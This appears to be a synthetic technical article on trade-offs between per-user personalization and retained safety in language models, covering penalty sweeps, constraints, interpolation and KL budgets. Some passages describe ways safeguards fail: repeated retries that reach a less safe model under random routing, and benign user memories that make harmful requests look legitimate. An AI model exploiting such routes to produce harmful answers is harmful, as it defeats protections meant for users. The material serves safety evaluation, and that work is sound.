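# Pareto frontiers between per-user fit and retained safety

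## Per-user fit, retained safety and the frontier between them

Personalization adapts a language model to the individual who uses it. An assistant may give one person short, blunt answers and another long explanations, and it may take account of a person's job, beliefs or health. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests and treat risky subjects with care. Personalization can weaken that training, so fit and safety need to be measured together. *Per-user fit* is how well the adapted model matches one person's preferences. *Retained safety* is how much of the base model's (the model before adaptation) safe behavior remains afterwards. A *Pareto frontier* shows the most safety that any available technique keeps at each level of fit.

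### How a model adapts to one person

Commercial systems usually personalize a model without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that deployed systems typically put information about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. This information may be a profile, such as the user's age, occupation and stated preferences, or a memory made up of passages from their earlier conversations. In their tests for *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrieve the three stored passages closest in meaning to the new question and place them before it.

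Other methods train parameters for each user, such as an adapter, which is a small set of weights added to a fixed base model. Kirk and colleagues used a related design in which the system places ten learned vectors for each user ahead of the prompt and trains the model's own weights alongside them. Each user's vectors are a weighted mix from one shared bank, so people with few recorded choices benefit from other users' data. Training can also continue during use. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model that updated its weights from a user's conversations started level with its comparison model and won over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions.

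A per-user reward model works more indirectly, by scoring candidate responses instead of writing them. It learns to score from one person's past choices between pairs of responses. A developer can then use the scores to train a chat model or to pick the best of several drafts.

Steering shifts a model toward a user's preferences while it generates text, either by adding a vector to its internal activations or by changing the probabilities of the next word. The strength is adjustable, and stronger steering is not always better. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), fit rose quickly as the model moved along a user-specific direction, then fell when it moved too far.

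### What the two axes measure

Researchers measure fit by the share of a person's choices that a model predicts correctly, the share of comparisons that the adapted model wins, or ratings from the people themselves. Ratings from real people are rare. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 participants from 52 countries, two years after they had first recorded their preferences, and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. The individually tuned model beat both the generic model and the one with user information in its prompt, but it only marginally beat a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences.

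So a good part of what looks like fit to one person may be fit to people in general. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Beyond a Global Norm*, which compared seven methods for matching a model's output to each user's sensitivity to toxic language. The best performer, which adds guidance and examples to the prompt, cut the distance to users' preferred responses by 47.4%. But it ranked among the worst at targeting its reductions to the particular kinds of toxicity each user disliked. It mostly made the text milder for everyone. A fit score needs a control, such as the same test with another user's profile or a pooled model, before it counts as evidence of personalization.

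The most common safety measure is the harmful-response rate, often called the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers unsafely. It misses some effects of personalization. Wang and colleagues found that profiles and retrieved memories worsened sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, by an average of 61.7% across 13 models, and a model can become much more sycophantic without answering any more harmful requests. A more fundamental problem with any fixed test is that the same response, such as guidance on medication doses, may be appropriate for one reader and dangerous for another. Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Personalization Meets Safety* that safety in personalized systems depends on the user. A retained-safety score thus applies only to the test used, and it means little without the base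 model's result on that test.

### Operating points, dominance and the frontier

An *operating point* is the pair of fit and safety scores that one setting of one technique produces. Take five invented points, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher being better on both axes:

| Point | Per-user fit | Retained safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: base model, no adaptation | 50 | 95 |
| B: technique 1, light setting | 60 | 93 |
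| C: technique 1, medium setting | 70 | 85 |
| D: technique 2 | 65 | 80 |
| E: technique 1, heavy setting | 80 | 70 |

One point *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. C dominates D because it scores higher on both fit (70 against 65) and safety (85 against 80), so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose D. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because C fits the user better and B is safer. The frontier consists of the points that no other available point dominates, here A, B, C and E.

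The frontier also shows how much safety is lost for each gain in fit. Going from A to B gains ten points of fit and loses two points of safety, while going from C to E gains another ten and loses fifteen. Which trade is worth making depends on the use and can't be determined from the frontier. The frontier can change, too. If somebody finds a technique that reaches a fit of 72 with a safety of 94, B and C will no longer be on it.

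Suppose a researcher had measured only A and E. Those two points would show that heavy adaptation lowered safety by 25 points in this case, but not how much moderate adaptation lowers it. A straight line between them passes through a safety of about 78 at a fit of 70, nearly seven points below what technique 1 achieves at C. The real curve could equally well fall below the line. To find out, the researcher would need to measure several settings of the same technique on the same base model, because a frontier drawn across different models mixes the technique's effect with the models' own differences. The researcher needs such a curve before asking about the shape of the trade-off or summarizing it with a figure such as hypervolume, the area that a set of points dominates.

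### The "personalization tax"

Most evidence on per-user adaptation is of the two-point kind. The best-known example, *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compares eight methods of learning individual preferences on three datasets. The methods range from an untouched reward model and one trained on pooled choices, both reference points, to separate reward models for each user and a "personalized" reward model that learns shared and individual patterns together.

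The datasets differ in how much their users disagree. P-SOUPS is synthetic, and its six simulated users have opposed tastes by design, so they disagree on every comparison. Personal-LLM is also synthetic and uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people. Reddit TL;DR contains real judgments of summaries by five annotators. They disagreed on 49% of the items, but a simple majority vote still predicts each annotator's choices with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.87, which leaves little for personalization to add. On Personal-LLM, the accuracy of a majority vote drops to 0.33 for one of the users.

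The gains in fit followed that pattern. With the largest training sets, the personalized reward model predicted 86% of choices on P-SOUPS, compared with 49% for the pooled model, and 88% on Personal-LLM, compared with 74%. On TL;DR its lead was only four points, 68% to 64%.

Dong and colleagues then looked for what they call a personalization tax, a loss of general ability caused by fitting a model to individual users. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on users' preferences, and scored it before and after on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. They report declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning. The per-user models lost ground on Personal-LLM and P-SOUPS but held steady on TL;DR. The scores below list fit (accuracy in predicting users' choices) first and RewardBench safety second.

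| Reward model | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.62 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.92 | 0.51 / 0.92 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.49 / 0.70 |
| One model, given the user's ID | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.70 |
| Separate model per user | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.82 |

The falls of 20 points or more in safety and reasoning occurred in the pooled model and the model that received user IDs, both on P-SOUPS. Separate per-user models lost four points in safety and one in reasoning on Personal-LLM, and ten in safety and seven in reasoning on P-SOUPS. On all three datasets, the per-user models had higher fit and higher safety than the pooled model. Much of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning on preference data in general, and personalization, at least in this form, seems to have reduced it.

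The per-user models and the untouched model show a trade-off on two datasets. On P-SOUPS, the per-user models gained 15 points of fit and lost 10 points of safety. The experiment did not include a gentler round of fine-tuning, so how much safety that would have lost is unknown. These are also reward models, and a lower RewardBench score means that the model more often ranks the worse of two prepared answers higher. This would harm users only if a developer used those rankings to train or filter a chat model, and the experiment did not test generated text.

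### Each user has a separate frontier

Fit varies from user to user, and safety can too. A single setting of a technique therefore produces a different operating point for each user, and each user has their own frontier. Most published points are averages across users.

In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2025) found that the safety and usefulness of a model's responses can vary widely with the user's identity. They gave models a one-line system prompt stating who the user was, such as a senior citizen, a Hindu or a non-binary person, and repeated this for 31 identities. They measured safety as the share of unsafe prompts that drew no harmful response, and utility as accuracy on general tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions. This utility score measures competence, not how well a response fits the user.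 An identity label is also a coarse stand-in for an actual person.

They summarize the spread in a personalization bias score. For each identity *u*, write *f(u)* for its pair of utility and safety scores, and μ for the average pair over all identities. The score is the root-mean-square distance between them:

PB = √( mean over *u* of ‖*f(u)* − μ‖² )

A score of zero would mean that every identity gets the same treatment. Vijjini and colleagues report scores from 1.63 to 4.76 for openly available models. When Llama-3.1 8B was prompted to tailor its responses to the user's background, safety was 62% for Hispanic users and 85% for Caucasian users, a difference that an average over all 31 identities would hide. The spread in safety was about four times as large with this prompt as with the plain one.

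A technique can dominate another on average but be dominated by it for a particular user. Suppose technique X gives one user a fit of 90 and a safety of 95, and a second user a fit of 60 and a safety of 75. Technique Y gives the first user a fit of 70 and a safety of 85, and the second a fit of 70 and a safety of 80. X dominates Y on average, with a fit of 75 and a safety of 85 against 70 and 82.5, but Y dominates X for the second user.

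In experiments by Dong and colleagues, a personalized reward model fit users better on average than separate per-user models on Personal-LLM. But for the one simulated user whose tastes ran against the majority, its accuracy was only 0.57, compared with 0.71 for the separate model. They report a single safety figure per method and dataset, so it is unknown whether that user's loss of safety also differed from other users'.

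Separate frontiers for different groups of users have been drawn outside language models. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) plots them for three cohorts of users of Pinterest's recommender system and reports that they differ in shape. Casual users had considerable room for improvement, but for core users only one of the settings improved both of the platform's target metrics at once. Neither metric is a safety score, but the method would also work with one.

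### When user information raises safety

Results on the PENGUIN benchmark are evidence that fitting answers to the user does not always make them less safe. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of the person asking. Six models answered every question with and without the profile, and the profile raised the average safety score by 43.2%, from 2.79 to 4.00 on a five-point scale. The profile helps because a vague reassurance may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with a history of self-harm, and a model can allow for that history only if it has the information. When the models received a single attribute, mental health raised the score most (from 3.12 with none to 3.97) and gender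 least (to 3.33).

The score measures more than safety, though. According to *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, it averages three ratings: sensitivity to risk, empathy, and alignment with the user's situation. The last is close to what this field otherwise counts as fit, so the two axes partly overlap. Alignment probably does not account for the whole gain, because to lift the average by 1.21 points on its own, it would have had to rise by 3.63 on a scale that spans four. The use of GPT-4o as the judge is also a reason for caution, although its scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.92) on 350 sampled cases.

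User information can also make models less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless memories of a user's everyday life and then sent them harmful requests. The models gave harmful responses 15.8% to 243.7% more often than the same models without memory. These relative increases can start from a low base. For one simulated user on one test, the rate rose from 1.4% to 5.8%. The memories seem to supply an innocent explanation for the request. For example, a model with a record of someone's hiking trips may take a dangerous question about fire for a question about campfires. Consistent with this, the rate rose mainly where the memories and the harmful request shared a theme.

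The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of safety. PENGUIN uses legitimate questions from people who may be vulnerable, and context reveals a risk that the question alone does not. Guo and colleagues use requests that a model should refuse whoever is asking, and context makes them look acceptable. The same profile could plausibly raise a model's score on one test and lower it on the other. A trade-off between fit and safety therefore has to be shown for a given technique, set of users and safety test, rather than assumed.

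The direction of a curve can be surprising. In an additional experiment, Vijjini and colleagues increased the number of identity attributes in the prompt from two to ten, across several settings. Safety gradually rose and MMLU accuracy gradually fell. They did not measure whether the longer descriptions made the responses suit their users better, so the results show how safety varies with general competence but not with per-user fit.

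## Tracing a frontier by varying the weight on safety

One technique yields many operating points if a researcher trains the model several times and puts a different emphasis on safety each time. Training minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. Here the loss has two parts:

total loss = user loss + λ × safety loss

The user loss measures how poorly the model predicts one person's choices or preferred responses. The safety loss rises as the model behaves less safely, for instance as it becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request. The safety weight λ sets how much the safety loss counts relative to the user loss. At λ = 0 the safety loss has no effect on training, and at a very large λ the model hardly adapts to the user.

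### The procedure

The researcher picks a range of weights, say 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and trains a fresh copy of the same base model at each one. The researcher keeps the user data and all other settings the same, including the learning rate, which also affects how far a model moves from the base model. The researcher then tests every copy for fit and safety on questions not used in training, plots the results together with the base model's, and drops each dominated point. The remaining points are an estimate of the technique's frontier.

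Dropping dominated points introduces a small bias. If two settings are equally good and one scores higher by chance on the test, that one is kept, so the remaining points look slightly better than they are. Retesting them on fresh prompts corrects for this.

The losses are also only proxies for the scores on the plot. A model can lower its safety loss by reproducing the wording of the example refusals more closely, without answering fewer harmful requests. A setting that is optimal for the two losses may therefore be dominated on the scores.

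For personalization the main obstacle is cost. Each user has a separate frontier, so six settings for a thousand users means 6,000 training runs.

### Penalty and constraint

A penalty puts a price on lost safety but sets no limit to it. The alternative is to fix the limit and look for the best fit within it:

minimize the user loss, subject to safety loss ≤ ε

The researcher then varies the limit ε instead of the penalty weight λ. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, state both forms and use the penalty to solve the constrained problem. This generally works in convex problems, where the loss surface is a single bowl, because each limit has a matching λ. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of constraints over fixed penalties, points out that a limit may then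 have no matching λ. It also objects that penalties take a lot of effort to tune and let training trade away what was meant to be a requirement.

Limits have a further advantage when the model adapts to individuals, because the same λ does not keep the same amount of safety for everyone. At equal λ, the model of someone who always prefers answers without warnings will probably lose more safety than the model of someone whose recorded choices are all about recipes, because the first person's choices put much more pressure on the model's safe behavior. A limit keeps the measured safety loss under the same ceiling for all users and lets the fit vary.

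### Limiting how often safety regresses

A limit on the average rise in safety loss can hide serious failures. For example, if fine-tuning leaves the loss unchanged on 90 of 100 safety prompts and raises it by 1 on the other 10, the average rise is 0.1. The model meets a limit of 0.1, even though the safe response has become about 2.7 times less likely on those 10 prompts.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, propose a *chance constraint* for fine-tuning in general, which limits how often safety regresses:

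P(rise in safety loss ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α

Here τ is the largest acceptable rise on a single prompt, compared with the model before fine-tuning, and α is the largest share of prompts that may exceed τ. With τ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the model in the example fails because 10% of the prompts exceed τ.

A count of violations changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp function that never falls below the count. A prompt whose loss rises by Δ contributes max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0), where β sets the steepness. At each step, the algorithm makes the ordinary fine-tuning update if the constraint allows it, and otherwise applies the smallest correction that restores compliance. The correction is a safety gradient multiplied by a coefficient recomputed at each step, so λ in effect changes during training. The method roughly doubles the time per step, and its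 guarantee weakens when training estimates the gradients from small batches.

The ramp is far stricter than the constraint it replaces. With the values used in the main experiments (τ = 0.1, β = 10, α = 0.05), it simplifies to 10Δ for any rise and zero otherwise. The average rise, with improvements counted as zero, must then stay below 0.005. This again limits an average, but improvements on easy prompts can't cancel failures on hard ones. The limit is also low enough to ensure that at most 5% of prompts exceed the threshold.

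Entesari and Fazlyab also varied these settings while fine-tuning a small Qwen model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with harmful examples making up half of the training data. They tried five values of τ from 0 to 0.2 and four of α from 0.01 to 0.2. The harmful-response rate stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 and accuracy between 0.92 and 0.935. They interpret this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is a safe default. But the settings change the results too little to be useful for tracing a frontier. In their main experiments, the harmful-response rate at a single setting had a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs, so much of the spread could be noise.

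The task may partly explain this, since the model already classified 94% of the reviews correctly before this fine-tuning and had little to gain. On grade-school math, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.63 and the harmful-response rate from 0.35 to 0.64, so there was a trade-off to trace. The chance-constrained model reached an accuracy of 0.27 with a harmful-response rate of 0.36. Looser limits might have raised accuracy further, but the sweep did not include the math task.

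### Points that no weight can reach

A weighted sum can miss good compromises however finely a researcher varies the weight. Take a base model with a fit of 50 and a safety of 98, a personalized model with 70 and 78, and a compromise with 60 and 85. None of the three dominates another. Now add up fit + *w* × safety for several weights *w*, with higher totals being better:

| Model (fit, safety) | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 |
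|---|---|---|---|
| Base (50, 98) | 99 | 148 | 246 |
| Compromise (60, 85) | 102.5 | 145 | 230 |
| Personalized (70, 78) | 109 | 148 | 226 |

No weight gives the compromise the highest total. On a plot, all pairs with the same total lie on a straight line, and *w* sets its slope. Maximizing the total means sliding this line outward until it touches the last available point. That point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. The compromise lies inside the hull, three points of safety below the straight line from the base model to the personalized one. If it had scored 60 and 92, it would have been beyond that line and would have had the highest total for any weight between about 0.72 and 1.66.

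Optimization researchers have long known that weighted sums can miss parts of a frontier. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) cites this as a reason not to rely on a series of weighted sums. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) determines when weighted sums can reach the whole frontier for models with too few parameters to fit every task at once.

*Position* gives an example in which the task is to minimize cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit, for *x* between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.6, the lowest permitted value of cos *x* is 0.8. No coefficient *c* gives this solution, because the penalized total, cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, is always lowest at one end of the range. For *c* below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and exceeds the limit. For *c* above 1, it is at 0, where sin *x* is 0, which is safer than necessary, and cos *x* is 1, which is higher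 than it needs to be.

In practice, the rule is less strict than the geometry suggests. The weights apply to training losses, while the plot shows test scores, and the relationship between the two can change the curve's shape. Training also usually stops before reaching the exact minimum. A sweep may therefore find points in what looks like a dent, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Filling the gaps by random mixing

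A developer who can't train a good compromise can still deliver one on average. Each time a request comes in, the system sends it to the personalized model with probability *p* and to the base model otherwise. With the two models above, the expected scores are:

fit = 50 + 20*p*, safety = 98 − 20*p*

At *p* = 0.5 this gives a fit of 60 and a safety of 88. Varying *p* from 0 to 1 traces the straight line between the two models' scores. This works whenever both scores are averages over individual responses, such as a share of safe answers or a mean rating.

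Mixing therefore removes the dents in expectation. The mix at *p* = 0.5 beats the trained compromise, which has the same fit but a safety of only 85. The line can serve as a minimum standard for any new technique, since a point below it is worse than a weighted random choice between two models the developer already has.

The averages apply only when people ask once. Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request and the personalized model answers it. At *p* = 0.5, a single attempt succeeds half the time, and at least one of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time. Lowering *p* to 0.1 only delays success, because the chance that at least one of 22 attempts succeeds is still about 90%. A user who keeps trying will reach the less safe model, so safety for that user is at most 78, and it could be lower if the base model answers some requests that the personalized model refuses.

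Choosing the model at random once per user instead of once per request removes the incentive to retry, at least until someone opens a new account. But half of the users then permanently have the less safe model and the other half get no personalization, so no individual user gets the operating point (60, 88). Random mixing is therefore reasonable for small harms that add up over many responses, such as a slightly biased tone, but a poor choice where a single answer can do serious damage.

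### How λ moves the two losses

Chen and colleagues prove two bounds on what the penalty form can cost in general fine-tuning. Both concern a gap between the model's loss on some data and the lowest loss that any model could reach there:

safety gap = O(1/λ) + mismatch

capability gap ≤ λ × conflict

The term O(1/λ) is at most a constant divided by λ. The mismatch is the difference between the safety data available for fine-tuning and the data that originally made the model safe, which the model's developer may never have released. The conflict measures how much the safety data and the new task's data differ on the right response to prompts that occur in both.

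Raising λ has diminishing returns for safety. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts 1/λ from 10 to 5, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 cuts 1/λ only from 1.11 to 1. Changing λ doesn't reduce the mismatch, so better safety data may help more than a heavier penalty. The bound on the capability gap grows in proportion to λ, but it is zero at every λ if the two sets of prompts don't overlap.

If this carries over to personalization, fitting a user's taste in recipes should reduce safety only slightly. Fitting how bluntly they want medical questions answered could reduce it much more, because safety data are likely to contain medical questions too.

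These are upper bounds, so the real gaps may be smaller. They also assume that training finds the exact minimum and that the model is flexible enough to reproduce each dataset's responses. To test the predictions, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated this as the model's safety training. They then fine-tuned it on other data with λ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Increasing λ lowered the loss on Orca and raised it on the new task. The capability gap was smallest for a dataset of code edits, which has little in common with Orca's prompts. When they replaced Orca with other safety data, data written by GPT-4 protected the model better than data written by an older model.

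The results match the theory, but Orca consists mostly of ordinary tasks such as summarization and reasoning. The experiment measured how well a model retains its earlier training and included no harmful requests.

### Three published sweeps

Three other studies vary a similar weight and measure harmful or toxic output directly. None of them adapts a model to a person.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) study models that improve by training on problems they generate themselves. After 500 steps of one such method, Llama-3.2-1B refused 72% of harmful requests, down from 96%. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues locate the internal features that drive refusal, less than 2% of the total, and penalize changes in how those features respond, using a KL divergence measured on the features instead of on the model's responses.

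As λ rose, the refusal rate recovered to about 90% at λ = 0.5. At larger weights, over-refusal rose sharply and capability fell slightly. Liu and colleagues chose λ = 0.8, which kept refusal of harmful requests above 95% and over-refusal below 18%. A model just under that limit would still refuse about one harmless request in six. A plot of refusal against capability would show almost none of this over-refusal. In personalization, the fit score would reflect it only if the test included sensitive but legitimate questions.

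The shape of this curve is more trustworthy than the values of λ. The paper reports safety above 95% in its main experiments with λ = 0.1, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of about 90% at λ = 0.5.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) penalize weight changes that do not lie along an "alignment direction", which they get by subtracting the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version. The penalty is λ times the squared size of those changes. In their main test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, with 10% harmful examples in the data. At λ = 0 (no penalty), the harmful-response rate was 17.6% and accuracy was 84.3%. At λ = 1, the harmful-response rate was 4.0% with the same accuracy, so the λ = 0 point is not on the frontier.

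Yang and colleagues report that accuracy stays stable until λ exceeds 10, and they recommend any value from 0.1 to 10. As a control, they penalized movement along the alignment direction instead. The harmful-response rate then stayed high at every λ, so the benefit depends on which changes the penalty restrains.

Their stable range may not hold for other tasks. Entesari and Fazlyab ran AsFT at λ = 1, well inside the recommended range, on their Qwen model with half of the data harmful. Accuracy on the film reviews was 0.95, close to the 0.97 of ordinary fine-tuning. On the math problems it was 0.14, compared with 0.63 for ordinary fine-tuning, so the penalty had blocked practically all learning. The harmful-response rate was low, at 0.35, but it was the same before fine-tuning.

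In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a short prefix of 50 learned vectors that steers a model toward the behavior of a safer one. They vary β, a setting in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favor one response over another. This β is not a weight on a separate safety loss, since it scales the preference term itself, but it plays a similar role in their sweep:

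| β | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.24 | about 10.8 |
| 0.3 | about 0.12 | about 13.2 |
| 0.7 | slightly below 0.12 | above 14 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected the text is to a language model, and a higher value suggests less fluent writing. Arif and colleagues call the result a "clear Pareto frontier" with its knee, the point after which further gains on one measure require larger losses on the other, at 0.3. No point dominates another, but with only three points the knee has to be the middle one, and a run at 0.2 or 0.5 might have moved it. Perplexity also doesn't measure per-user fit, since a fluent answer may be useless to the person who asked.

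### What too few settings hide

The values of λ in these studies have no common scale. In one study λ multiplies a divergence between feature activations, and in another it multiplies a squared distance between weights, so 0.5 in one is not comparable to 0.5 in the other. A researcher who borrows a range from another method may sample only a flat stretch of the frontier and conclude that retaining safety does not reduce per-user fit. It is safer to start with values that increase tenfold, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Chen and colleagues used evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 0.9, which cover less than one of those tenfold steps.

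After the first pass, the researcher can try more weights wherever neighboring operating points are far apart. If an intermediate weight produces an intermediate model, the first pass had only tried too few weights. If the result keeps jumping across the gap, however close together the two weights are, the gap is probably a dent. In the three-model example above, the jump happens at *w* = 1. More values of λ won't help there, so the researcher needs the constrained form or a random mix.

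The sweep should also include λ = 0, because without it nobody can see whether the penalty improves on plain fine-tuning.

Testing more settings helps little if each one is run only once. For the chance-constrained method on math, Entesari and Fazlyab report an average accuracy of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.11 over three runs. With that much noise, repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order of two neighboring settings, and a bend in the curve might disappear.

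### Interpolating between base and adapted weights

There is a much cheaper way to get intermediate models. The developer trains one adapted model without a safety penalty and then blends its weights with those of the base model:

blended weights = base weights + *a* × (adapted weights − base weights)

At *a* = 0 this is the base model, and at *a* = 1 it is the adapted one. If the adaptation is an adapter, the developer only needs to scale the adapter's contribution by *a*. Each user then needs one training run instead of one per setting, so the thousand users in the earlier example need 1,000 runs instead of 6,000. The tests still have to cover every value of *a*.

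Unlike random mixing, blending weights at *a* = 0.5 produces a single model with its own behavior. Its scores can lie above or below the straight line between those of the two original models. Someone who retries gets the same blended model every time and can't reach the fully adapted one.

Another bound by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to expect safety to improve as *a* falls. Near the original model, the safety gap grows by at most a constant times the distance the weights have moved, and halving *a* halves that distance. But the constant may be large. In their experiments, penalizing distance from the original weights kept the safety gap small but held back learning on the new task more than a penalty based on safety data did. Interpolation could hold back learning in the same way.

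Safety may also fall abruptly as *a* increases. Yang and colleagues measured how far they could push a model's weights in different directions before it became unsafe. Llama-2 tolerated 13 times as much movement along the alignment direction as along a harmful one, and for Gemma-2 the ratio was about 67. If adaptation moves the weights partly in a harmful direction, the model could stay safe at small values of *a* and then become unsafe over a short range. Testing at 0, 0.5 and 1 would locate that drop very roughly. The points just before it would be the valuable ones if fit had already risen by then. The steering experiments in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* showed that fit need not rise steadily either.

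Averaging two sets of parameters does not always produce intermediate behavior. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix to reduce toxicity and another to reduce gender bias. The toxicity prefix alone reduced the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. When they averaged the two prefixes, the rate went back to 100%, and the text was less fluent than with either prefix alone. Two separately trained prefixes probably have less in common than a base model and its own adapted version, so a blend of those two models may not fail in the same way.

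Interpolation is a good control for a λ sweep because it takes little compute. Suppose a safety penalty produces a model with a fit of 65 and a safety of 86, while scaling down the unpenalized model's adaptation gives 65 and 88. The penalty then did worse than adapting less, and it required an extra training run. A λ sweep shows a benefit from its safety loss only where its points lie above the interpolation curve.

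## Tracing a frontier by varying the KL budget

A KL budget limits how far a model's responses move from the base model's, however much the weights change, whereas scaling down an adapter limits the change in the weights. Varying the budget yields a series of operating points, as varying the safety weight does.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. For an adapted model π and a base model π₀:

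KL(π‖π₀) = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π

The KL divergence is zero if the adapted model and the base model respond identically, and it grows as the adapted model favors responses that the base model rarely gives. The logarithms are natural.

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller they can take, and the base model has only three possible responses. This user likes short answers and dislikes warnings.

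| Response | Base probability | User reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: suggests asking a pharmacist | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B: gives a dose with a warning | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C: gives a dose and nothing else | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The reward scores how well a response suits this user. The model's fit is its average reward, which here ranges from 0 to 2, while safety ranges from 0 to 1. The base model scores 0.70 on fit (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) and 0.80 on safety.

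### The best policy at each budget

Training usually enforces the budget through a penalty:

maximize average user reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀)

In this section λ is the KL penalty and not the safety weight. A high λ keeps the model close to the base model. The best policy, meaning the best set of response probabilities, has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula shifts the base model's probabilities toward responses with high rewards, and the shift is stronger when λ is low.

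Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the quantity to maximize gives, for any policy π:

average user reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀) = λ log Z − λ × KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

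With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 and then divides them by Z, which is 2.79. The new probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Fit rises from 0.70 to 1.35, at a KL divergence of 0.32.

No other policy with a KL of 0.32 or less can have a higher fit. If one did, it would also score higher on reward minus penalty at λ = 1, where π* already has the highest possible score. The same argument works at every λ, so each policy in a sweep over λ has the best reward for its KL. The sweep covers every budget because the curve is concave, which follows from average reward being linear in the response probabilities and KL being convex in them. The penalty and the constrained form therefore give the same policies. In practice, training adjusts weights instead of setting each probability directly, so it may end up below this curve.

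Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a policy stays within the budget and its reward is within ε of the best possible, its KL divergence from π* is at most ε/λ. Two methods that both come very close to the best possible reward must therefore give nearly the same responses, and so have nearly the same safety. A developer who wants a safer model at that budget has to change the reward, since switching between two such methods will make little difference.

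### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N needs no training. The system draws N responses from the base model, scores them with the reward and returns the one with the highest score. Raising N raises both the reward and the distance from the base model, so N can play the role of the budget. The KL divergence is at most:

log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula gives a KL of 0.64 for N = 4, 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. Many papers treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

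The formula is accurate when the N responses are almost certain to be different. It can be far too high when the base model often gives the same response, as it may do with a stock refusal. Plotting the formula instead of the true KL then makes best-of-N look less efficient than it is.

In the painkiller example, best-of-2 draws two responses and keeps the better one. It reaches a fit of 1.11 at a KL of 0.14, very close to the best possible fit of 1.13 at that KL. The formula gives a KL of 0.19.

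### How close training methods come to the limit

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain in reward at the optimum:

reward gain = λ × [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The result comes from averaging the expression for r(y) above over responses from π*, then over responses from π₀, and subtracting the second average from the first, which cancels the log Z terms. In the example, the gain of 0.65 equals 1 × (0.323 + 0.327). Earlier work had only an upper bound on the gain, proportional to the square root of the KL. That bound is exact when rewards are normally distributed, in which case doubling the gain requires four times the KL.

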